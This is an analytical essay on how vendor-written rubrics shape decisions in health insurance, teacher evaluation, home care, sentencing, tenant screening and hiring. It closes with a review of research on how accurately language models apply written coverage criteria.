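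He also found that financial considerations had affected how the company wrote them. Clinicians there had supported switching to the addiction criteria of the American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM), a nonprofit association, but the finance department wouldn't approve the change. A judge made these findings after hearing the evidence, whereas the claims in *Lokken* are allegations. The findings show in unusual detail how a preference for lower spending can shape criteria that look purely clinical.

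In 2020 Spero ordered the company to reconsider about 67,000 claims. A federal appeals court overturned much of his judgment in August 2023, in an opinion that replaced two earlier ones. It ruled that he had misread the insurance plans, which excluded care that fell short of generally accepted standards but didn't promise to cover all care that met them. The court rejected the order to reconsider the claims and sent part of the dispute, about the company's duties to its members, back to Spero's court.

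The appeal depended mainly on what the plans promised, much as *Lokken* now depends on UnitedHealth's description of who makes decisions. A patient who can show that a guideline falls below professional standards may still lose if nobody promised her that it would meet them. SB 855 addresses this by putting the standard into law, so it no longer depends on how an insurer words its plan.

Since January 2021, California-regulated insurers have had to judge the medical necessity of mental health and addiction treatment by generally accepted standards. To decide what level of care a patient needs, they must use the latest criteria from the nonprofit association for the relevant specialty, such as ASAM's for addiction, and they may not add stricter ones. They must give patients and providers the criteria for free. They must also test whether different reviewers reach the same answer, with a pass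 rate of at least 90%, but this doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

SB 855 affects a vendor's text more than any of the other rules, because it replaces that text with an association's criteria. A vendor can still sell software that applies those criteria, but it can't substitute its own view of who needs residential treatment. Illinois passed a similar law in 2021.

Choosing who writes the criteria based on their interests is a sensible response to *Wit*, but it doesn't make the criteria valid. Members of a specialty association earn their living by providing the treatment, so their criteria may be too generous, just as an insurer's may be too strict. Associations also rely on expert consensus where trials are lacking. If a similar law had covered radiation oncology, the specialists' society would have won its argument with eviCore over proton beam therapy for some pelvic tumours.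 That would help patients if proton beam therapy works better than the cheaper alternatives, but otherwise it would mostly raise costs.

SB 855 has not been shown to reduce wrongful denials or improve recoveries. California is a good place to study this because the law covers state-regulated insurance but not employers that pay claims themselves. Researchers could compare how denials, relapses and hospital admissions changed in the two groups after 2021. They would have to allow for the pandemic, and for insurers that voluntarily adopted the same criteria in plans the law doesn't cover.

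### Objections and federal preemption

Insurers and vendors told MACPAC that differences between these state laws raise the cost of compliance, and one insurer said the process for approving new software varies by state and takes a lot of time. A Medicaid insurer worried that federal rules could prevent innovations that shorten approval times, and that it might struggle to meet its deadlines without more automation. State officials said the 2024 prior authorization rule had already strained their budgets and staff.

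Requiring human review of denials should do little to slow approvals, because software can still approve clear cases at once. The worry about delay is more persuasive against detailed testing and reporting duties, which might hold up a useful tool. But some insurers and states told MACPAC that they were reluctant to adopt automation because there was no federal guidance, so clear rules could sometimes speed adoption.

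Cost is a better objection to strict rules on authority and authorship. Many treatments have never been tested in a large trial, so an insurer that needs one to justify a refusal will pay for some care that does nothing. If it doesn't need one, it can refuse effective care that hasn't been studied well. Medicare's rule puts most of the risk of weak evidence on the insurer. That seems fair for a programme that promises members the same coverage as traditional Medicare, though taxpayers bear part of the cost.

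The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. An executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. In 2026 the administration released a framework asking Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. According to KFF, preemption could nullify state protections on AI in prior authorization, but the framework would also let states keep enforcing general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. As of May 2026, KFF considered it an open question whether the insurance laws would count as general laws of this kind.

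The framework consists of recommendations, and an executive order can't repeal a state law, so state laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. One recommendation would stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. A vendor might invoke it if an insurer used the vendor's planning tool to cut off care illegally.

SB 855 would probably survive a federal law aimed at AI, because it governs the criteria whether a nurse or a computer applies them. The laws on automated review are more vulnerable to preemption. If Congress defined AI broadly enough to include if-then rules, preemption could remove state protections for a patient whose insurer runs a guideline as software, but not for a patient whose insurer has a nurse apply the same guideline from a printed page.

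## Where else do vendors' criteria decide people's cases?

Teachers, disabled people, criminal defendants, tenants and job applicants have gone to court over rubrics that outside organisations wrote. They relied on constitutional due process, civil rights statutes and other laws that play little part in the insurance cases.

### Teachers in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which it licensed from the software company SAS. Nine teachers and their union sued. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains how the scores worked.

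EVAAS compares how much a teacher's students improve on standardised tests with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and gives the teacher the lowest of five ratings if the resulting index is below −2.

Two teachers whose classes both fall three points short of the average can get different ratings. The first has few students and a standard error of 2 points, so her index is −1.5. The second has many students and a standard error of 1.2, so hers is −2.5, and only she gets the lowest rating. That is defensible, because the district can be surer that the second result isn't bad luck, but it means the rating partly measures how much data the district has.

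By the parameter test, SAS controlled the measurement, while the district decided how a low score would affect a teacher's career. From 2012 to 2014, the district based half of a teacher's overall rating on student performance. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, whom it identified by their EVAAS scores, and judged principals partly on whether it met that goal.

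SAS refused to show its algorithms to the teachers or even to the district, which didn't check the scores itself. The teachers' expert had more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Finding a mistake would not have helped much, because the district told teachers that correcting one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' results.

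In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers could take their procedural due process claim to trial. Procedural due process requires the government to give people a fair chance to respond before it takes away something they have a legal right to keep, such as a job. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed and could not be retested. The teachers had no way to recheck their scores either.

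The district objected that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but he said the answer was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

He was also unpersuaded by the argument that a score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. Given the district's targets, he thought no hearing officer could freely disregard it. Few teachers seem to have taken the question to a hearing. The union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had tried to end over low scores, and all of them resigned, retired or took another post without a termination hearing.

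The teachers lost their argument that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching. They said its scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain classes. Education Week (2017) mentions teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving students in this context. But the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its goal, and one of the teachers' experts accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

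Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. This is close to the distinction between fidelity and validity, and the teachers won only on fidelity. A district might have satisfied him by publishing its model in full, even if the model was poor.

The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers couldn't independently check. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. The union had an interest in calling the settlement a victory, but the district had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016.

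### Home care in Arkansas

SAS is a company with a product to protect, whereas interRAI, which wrote Arkansas's home care algorithm, is a nonprofit network of academics who design health assessments. Its algorithm was no easier on the people it assessed.

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for attendants who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began using interRAI's algorithm, which sorted people into groups based on the answers from an assessment. Each person's group determined their hours. State officials had a reasonable motive for the change, since two nurses might give the same person different hours.

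These systems group people whose care has tended to take similar amounts of time. Like length-of-stay averages, they describe the care people typically get rather than the care they need. Whoever sets the hours for each group also decides how much unmet need the state will accept.

In 2016, the state cut care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, according to an order that year by federal judge D.P. Marshall. Ledgerwood and others also sued in state court, alleging that the switch had reduced hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

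The litigation also uncovered mistakes in the software, which a contractor had written from interRAI's design. The software left out a version of the rules that accounted for diabetes, and it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. A programmer could fix these departures from the design, but that would only have given people the hours the design specified, and many of the cuts were part of the design.

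InterRAI's nonprofit status removed one motive for making the criteria strict. It didn't give Dobbs a way to question the weights, stop the contractor from making errors or prevent the state from assigning too few hours to a group. Responsibility was also split among three organisations, so to find out why her hours had fallen, a person first had to work out which organisation had caused the drop.

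In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new rule. The following year a trial judge struck the rule down because the state hadn't given the public proper notice. Neither court had to decide how many hours a person with cerebral palsy needs. Arkansas later adopted a different method.

### Sentencing in Wisconsin

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells to courts and prisons. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, based on criminal records and an interview. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process because Northpointe kept the weights secret.

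The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his scores, even though he couldn't see how Northpointe combined them. The sentencing judge also had other grounds for the sentence. In the Houston case, Smith noted that the Wisconsin court had approved the score only as a "non-determinative factor", whereas Houston had based a dismissal policy on its scores.

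The Wisconsin court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They can't rely on it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the reports they receive must include written warnings. One is that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. It's hard to see how a judge should use that warning, because it gives no guidance on whether to adjust a particular defendant's score, or by how much.

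#### Two definitions of a fair score

ProPublica published the best-known study of this question two months before the ruling. It found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not reoffended within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both claims were accurate.

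An invented example shows how that can happen. Each group has 1,000 defendants, but more people in Group A reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 450 | 300 |
| High risk, don't reoffend | 300 | 200 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 50 | 100 |
| Low risk, don't reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| Share of high-risk defendants who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of low-risk defendants who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
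| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 60% | 33% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 10% | 25% |

The score is fair by Northpointe's definition, because "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, but unfair by ProPublica's, because people in Group A who will not reoffend are almost twice as likely as those in the other group to be labeled high risk.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the conflict is a matter of arithmetic:

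F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

- F is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.
- p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- v is the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend.
- m is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.

If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, F must differ too, unless the score never wrongly rates anyone high risk.

A vendor could equalise F, the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, at 33% in both groups by moving about 333 of Group A's 750 high-risk defendants to low risk at random. But 43% of the defendants rated low risk in Group A would then reoffend, compared with 20% in Group B, so a judge could no longer read a low-risk rating the same way for both groups.

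More data wouldn't settle which definition is right. A judge deciding whom to release might care most that a label means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about his chance of a false alarm. The data are also flawed because researchers count new arrests or charges, not crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, p is wrong, and a score can satisfy Northpointe's definition while reproducing the difference in policing.

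Northpointe's scores came closer to satisfying the first definition, and Wisconsin's judges received them without any legislature having chosen between the two.

### Tenants and SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a government subsidy that pays much of a poorer tenant's rent. According to the Guardian, SafeRent's 11-page report gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her application, but didn't explain how the company had calculated the score. The building's managers told her they couldn't override the result.

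Louis and others sued in 2022, alleging that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent while ignoring the voucher, and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. If a flat costs $2,000 a month and a voucher covers $1,400, the landlord's main risk is that the tenant won't pay the remaining $600. A poor credit card record is much weaker evidence that a tenant will fail to pay $600 than that they will fail to pay the full $2,000. If the allegation is right, the score protected landlords from a risk that the government had mostly taken on.

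SafeRent argued that landlords make the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge let fair housing claims against the company proceed. It settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars SafeRent for five years from giving landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score for voucher holders.

That condition goes further than anything the Houston teachers or Loomis obtained, because it requires evidence that the score works for the people being scored. But it came from a negotiation, so no court has found the old score invalid or discriminatory.

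### Job applicants and Workday

Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications, is still fighting a similar case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued it in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

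The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, then rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". This favours applicants whose experience appears in their paperwork as recognisable skills, much as InterQual's frailty criteria favour patients whose symptoms someone wrote down. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, which would favour applicants who resemble those staff. Workday disputes this, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026).

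#### Can a vendor count as the employer?

Workday argued that discrimination law didn't apply to it because it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants.

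She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly took part in that decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

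At that stage Lin had to treat Mobley's factual allegations as true. She dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let his claims of *disparate impact* proceed. Such claims allege that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and they don't require proof of intent.

In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Workday's liability under that law would be direct and wouldn't depend on its customers' liability, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a commentary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood for the law firm Duane Morris. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that Lin let one plaintiff pursue a claim based on her asthma and history of cancer. The plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave.

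#### Who has the evidence?

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected it, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend that other companies organise their testing the same way. That is sensible advice for a company expecting a lawsuit, but if vendors follow it, the best evidence on whether a rubric is fair may stay secret.

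Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand the data from them. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

#### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Lin allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard the plaintiffs had to meet a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action as well.

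Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news site's summary of the two filings, reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer turns on and configures the features, and that there's no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

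The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed Workday feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. If the features made a large difference, the applicants' accounts might have differed between the two groups.

But a list of rejections can't reveal a moderate effect, because most applications fail anyway. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If a feature lowered an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, she would get a quarter fewer offers, but her rejection rate would rise only from 92% to 94%.

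The same arithmetic weakens Mobley's own story as evidence. Even without discrimination, an applicant with a 3% chance at each job would have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Comparing older and younger applicants at the same employers, before and after those employers enabled a feature, would be much more informative. That would require applicants' ages, which Workday says are not in the data the plaintiffs obtained.

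### What recurs, and what is different about health insurance

| Rubric | Author | Who had to defend it | Main legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAAS | SAS | School district | Due process | No dismissals over scores that teachers can't check |
| Arkansas home care | interRAI, with a contractor's code | State agency | Public notice of new rules | Courts blocked the rule |
| COMPAS | Northpointe | State of Wisconsin | Due process | Limits on use and written warnings |
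| SafeRent score | SafeRent | Vendor | Fair housing law | No scores for voucher holders without validation, for five years |
| Workday's features | Workday and a firm it bought | Vendor | Employment discrimination law | Undecided |

The organisations involved tend to give inconsistent defences. Workday and SafeRent said that their customers decide, Houston said that its hearing officers could ignore the score, and UnitedHealth says that physicians decide without relying on nH Predict. Louis's building managers, however, said that they couldn't ignore a score. Each claim might be true of a particular case, but a person who gets a refusal needs someone to accept responsibility for both the criteria and the final decision.

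When people sued the government, judges mostly examined procedure. In discrimination cases, judges get closer to the rubric's values because they look at who loses under it, but they do so by comparing groups. An 18-day limit on nursing care that cut off patients of every race and age at the same rate would probably survive a discrimination challenge, even if it was too short for all of them.

A patient in a private plan would also struggle to use the Houston teachers' argument, because constitutional due process applies to governments, not to companies like UnitedHealthcare. Patients whose care comes under WISeR may have a better chance, because Medicare itself runs that program.

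Wrong decisions are easier to identify in health insurance than in the other sectors. Medicare's rules define what a patient is entitled to, so an auditor can reread the patient's file and conclude that a denial was wrong. No law defines who deserves a particular job or flat, and judging a risk score requires years of follow-up and an agreed definition of fairness.

Insurers, however, have a stronger financial incentive to use strict criteria than employers or landlords do. An employer that rejects a good applicant still has to fill the post, and a landlord who turns away a good tenant may lose rent, so both lose something when a rubric is too strict. An insurer that refuses to cover a stay keeps the money unless the patient appeals or falls ill again at its expense. Arkansas had a similar incentive, because the state paid for the hours its algorithm awarded.

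Patients also can't wait as long. The Houston teachers could still benefit from a ruling that took three years, but a woman with a broken hip needs an answer before the facility discharges her.

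## How faithfully do language models apply a written rubric?

A language model can read a medical file in minutes, which could help a patient with a broken hip get an answer in time. But speed is useful only if the model applies the criteria as written. How accurately it applies them is a separate question from whether they are good, since a model could apply a bad rubric perfectly.

### From the file to an answer

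Suppose a model is reviewing Mrs Brown's request under the invented 50-metre rule. It has to do five things:

1. Find the facts. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, describe patient records that often run to hundreds of pages and frequently arrive by fax, so the note about her walking may be hard to find.
2. Match each fact to a criterion. Her 52 metres count only if she walked them without hands-on help.
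3. Interpret vague terms. "Medically stable" might or might not include a patient whose fever ended this morning.
4. Combine the answers. The rule mixes AND with OR, so failing one criterion doesn't always decide the case.
5. Report uncertainty. If nobody recorded a distance, the model should flag the gap.

Designers can make a model apply a rule in separate steps. *CMQCIC-Bench* (2025), a Chinese test of how well models calculate indicators of medical quality, includes a prompt that does this. The model splits a rule into smaller rules, lists the facts each one needs, writes out the logic that connects them, and looks up each fact in the record. It must quote the original text for each fact, or answer "Not Sure" if the record doesn't contain it. A nurse can then see where a mistake happened. If the model gives only a final verdict, two mistakes could cancel out without anyone noticing.

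Uncertainty can also get lost between two systems that both work correctly. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose symptoms most likely come from gastro-oesophageal disease, but who has a 30% chance of having one of three serious conditions. A coverage rule that considers every possible diagnosis puts the risk at 5.57% and approves the imaging request. If the request carries only the code for the likeliest diagnosis, the rule puts the risk at 0.1% and denies it. Passing on the probabilities doesn't help if the rule approves imaging only when a serious diagnosis is more likely than not, because that rule would deny the request either way.

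### How small errors add up

Suppose a patient must meet six criteria, and the model is right about each one 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly approves an eligible patient is:

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

About one eligible patient in six would fail the screen. An ineligible patient who fails a single criterion would be wrongly approved only if the model is wrong about that criterion and right about the other five, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97⁵, or about 2.6%. The model is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, but because patients must meet all six, its mistakes mostly affect eligible patients.

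If meeting any one of the six criteria were enough, the imbalance would reverse, and a patient who met none would have a 17% chance of approval. When a guideline's author chooses between "all of the following" and "any of the following", they also influence who is harmed by the model's mistakes.

Real errors are rarely independent. The table holds accuracy on each criterion at 97% and varies only how the errors are spread across eligible patients' files.

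| How the errors fall | Eligible patients correctly approved |
|---|---|
| Never more than one per file | 82% |
| Independently | 83% |
| 2% of files go wrong on all six criteria; in the rest, each criterion has a 1% error rate | 92% |
| All six criteria go wrong together, in 3% of files | 97% |

Independent errors are therefore close to the worst case. A model that overlooks the therapist's notes may get several criteria wrong at once, but those errors spoil one patient's result instead of several.

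Errors can also cluster by type of patient, which is more worrying. A model with an average accuracy of 97% might make occasional random errors, or it might get a criterion wrong for every patient who uses a walking frame. Running the model again wouldn't help in the second case, because it would probably repeat the mistake.

*The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes* shows errors adding up in real records, although the task was to select patients for a hypothetical research study. When a note met one of the four criteria, GPT-4, now an old model, recognised this between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the criterion. Multiplying the four rates gives about 88%, but GPT-4 got all four criteria right in only 75% of responses, mainly because it recognised only 22% of the documents that were *not* admission notes. It got the other three criteria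 right in 90% of responses. A test that included only patients who met the criteria would not have revealed this problem.

Models can also apply a written rule better than professionals do. *Large Language Model (LLM)-Predicted and LLM-Assisted Calculation of the Spinal Instability Neoplastic Score* tested a model on a points system for judging how unstable cancer has made a patient's spine. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference scores, the model reached 0.990, clinicians working alone 0.968, and clinicians with the model's help 0.993. The model was weakest at scoring the quality of the bone lesion. A mistake on one item changes a points total only slightly, whereas a mistake on a required criterion in the six-criterion rule can reverse the decision.

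### Tests on coverage criteria

In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) measured unjustified approvals and unjustified denials separately. They tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 222 invented cases, giving them South Korea's national coverage rules for cancer drugs. A third of the cases were eligible, a third were ineligible, and the rest lacked a fact that the rules required, so the right answer was that eligibility could not yet be determined. Cancer specialists and a utilization review nurse checked the reference answers and initially agreed on 95% of them.

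The models got 39 of 888 judgements wrong (4%) when the facts settled the case, but 196 of 444 (44%) when a necessary fact was missing. In 188 of those 196 errors they called the patient eligible, and in the other eight they called her ineligible.

Most of the errors were unjustified approvals, the opposite of what the six-criterion calculation would suggest. The calculation assumes that models are equally likely to misjudge met and unmet criteria, but these models tended to treat missing facts as favourable. Unjustified approvals do not necessarily help patients, because South Korea's insurer reviews claims after treatment and can refuse to pay for a drug the hospital has already given, often at a cost of $2,200 to $4,400 per cycle.

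Seo and colleagues used a strict answer key, which treats a fact as missing if it isn't recorded. A doctor who sees no record of earlier treatment might reasonably conclude that there wasn't any, so some of the "errors" may be sensible medical reasoning. But how to treat a blank is a value choice, as it was for Mrs Brown's unrecorded walking distance, and here the models' output did not disclose that choice.

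The models also overlooked conditions that appeared only in subheadings or footnotes, such as a requirement that certain drugs come from designated hospitals. For uterine cancer, where one regimen had 11 conditions, they recognised only 17% of the incomplete cases. Telling them to check every condition step by step made no significant difference, so a prompt like the one in *CMQCIC-Bench* may not be enough.

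#### Real requests

Selvaraj and colleagues tested their employer Anterior's prior authorization software on 7,166 real requests under 27 guidelines. It can recommend approval or escalate a request to a person, but it never recommends denial. Nurses also chose between approval and escalation for each request.

| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Software approved | 2,901 | 230 |
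| Software escalated | 203 | 3,832 |

The software disagreed with the nurses in 6% of cases. It approved 5.7% of the requests they escalated and escalated 6.5% of those they approved, so its errors were fairly balanced.

None of these disagreements is itself a wrongful denial. The 203 patients whose requests the software escalated unnecessarily would have faced a longer wait and a risk of denial by a later reviewer. The 230 "false approvals" may include patients whom a physician would also have approved. The comparison shows how closely the software matches nurses, who can also misread a guideline. If the nurses could see the software's recommendation, some of the agreement may come from their deferring to it.

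The company mainly wanted to know whether the software made more mistakes for some groups than for others. Error rates were similar across sex, age and a rough measure of income, but too few records mentioned race to support a firm conclusion about it. The error rate also counts needless escalations and wrong approvals together. If the software needlessly escalated 6% of one group's requests and wrongly approved 6% of another's, both groups would have the same error rate, but only the first would face extra delays.

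#### The whole job

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole process of reviewing a request, which involves more than comparing facts with criteria. In a simulated insurer's office, a model has to take in a request, check the policy, pass the case between the nurse's and physician's roles, and issue a decision. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 41.3% of the insurer's tasks. A health care worker completed four of five tasks, too small a sample for a precise comparison. The models tested were leading ones in the spring of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

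A model could reach the right decision and still fail by skipping a required step, so the 41.3% pass rate isn't the share of correct decisions. It also doesn't distinguish wrongful approvals from wrongful denials. Across all 30 combinations of model and software, about 17% of failures on the insurer's tasks involved misreading the rule. Another 31% involved a wrong medical or procedural judgement, often by a model that had the right rule and evidence. In the rest, the models mostly skipped steps, misused the software or got stuck.

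Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the handbook that the models worked from. Without the operating procedures, GPT-5.5's score on the insurer's tasks fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Without the medical library, which contained the coverage policies and drug criteria, the score barely changed. Perhaps few tasks depended on the library's exact text. GPT-5.5 may also have relied on typical criteria learned in training, which would be a problem at an insurer whose criteria are unusual.

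Changing the cut-off in the invented rule from 50 to 60 metres could separate these explanations. Mrs Brown should then qualify, so a model that still rejected her would not be applying the text it was given.

#### Leaving the logic to ordinary software

In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) gave the language model a smaller part of the task. A search model finds the passages in a health plan that govern a procedure, the language model turns them into if-then rules, and ordinary software runs the rules. The system was about 87% accurate on average against human determinations, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 alone, and cut the cost of running the models by 44%. Hassanzadeh works for Optum, which owns InterQual.

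The task was to decide whether a plan covers a type of procedure, which is narrower than judging whether it is medically necessary for a patient. With this design, the software will always combine AND and OR conditions correctly, and a reviewer can trace each result to a passage. But if the language model writes a rule incorrectly, the software will apply the mistake to everyone.

### One text, several readings

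Even models that read carefully can interpret the same text differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) studied this by having three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave.

Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the document rather than carelessness.

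In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the response gave a simplified educational example. Claude accepted the response because it made clear that the bank's real method was unavailable. o3 objected that the response had no disclaimer about financial advice. Two insurance reviewers could similarly disagree over whether a note saying "walks with supervision" means that a patient walks without help.

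The test deliberately used requests that force a choice between two values, so the models would probably agree more often on routine ones. Still, the result can depend heavily on how a company combines several judges' answers. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which five OpenAI models differed most. All five models broke the rules on 9.7% of these requests when the judges decided by majority vote, and on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. An insurer that used three models to screen requests would have to make the same choice, and it would work much like eviCore's dial.

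Changing the judge can also change a model's score. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Claude model that graded their test with GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6's overall score fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%, so Claude's lead shrank from about seven percentage points to about one. The layout of a guideline can affect accuracy too. When Seo and colleagues converted the Korean guideline from its original PDF to structured text, the accuracy of the two Claude models fell by more than ten percentage points.

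#### Judging without criteria

When the text gives no guidance, irrelevant facts may affect the result. In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to act as an insurer's reviewer and choose between a forearm tissue flap and a simple skin graft to rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery. The flap costs more but often works better. The patients had identical cancers, and the prompt included no coverage criteria.

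Among 30-year-old men, GPT-4o chose the flap for 73% of Asian patients, 60% of white patients and 30% of Black patients. Its explanations never mentioned race or sex. When the researchers added details about the tumour and stated that the flap would give better results, it chose the flap at least 99% of the time for every combination of age, sex and race, but only 60% of the time for users of illicit drugs.

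The exact gaps aren't reliable estimates, because they changed with the prompt's wording. GPT-4o chose the flap for 54% to 60% of 30-year-old white patients when the prompt gave their sex, but for only 24% to 39% when it gave their socioeconomic status instead. The experiment also doesn't measure how faithfully a model applies a rubric, because there was no rubric to follow. But it suggests that precise criteria and complete records can protect patients from some of a model's biases.

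#### Models that apply the customer's policy

Some developers build models to apply written criteria that the customer supplies. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a setup for one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The policy and the material to judge go into separate parts of the prompt, and the model gives its reasoning separately from its verdict. *RePolicy* (2026) lists two others: DynaGuard, which enforces user-defined policies, and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which makes safety judgements against stated criteria.

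These models are attractive because a customer can change a rule by editing a document, without retraining the model. An insurer could in principle supply a coverage guideline. But developers designed the models mainly to screen for harmful content or unsafe actions by AI agents, so good results on safety policies wouldn't show that they can apply a coverage rule with many conditions and footnotes. The models also have to interpret vague words. Written conventions like MCG's can narrow the range of interpretations, but only where someone has already noticed a disagreement.

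### When the rubric is the reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer and gradually changes to earn higher rewards. A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether medical advice is good. So developers write a list of criteria for each question, and another model, the judge, marks which of them an answer meets.

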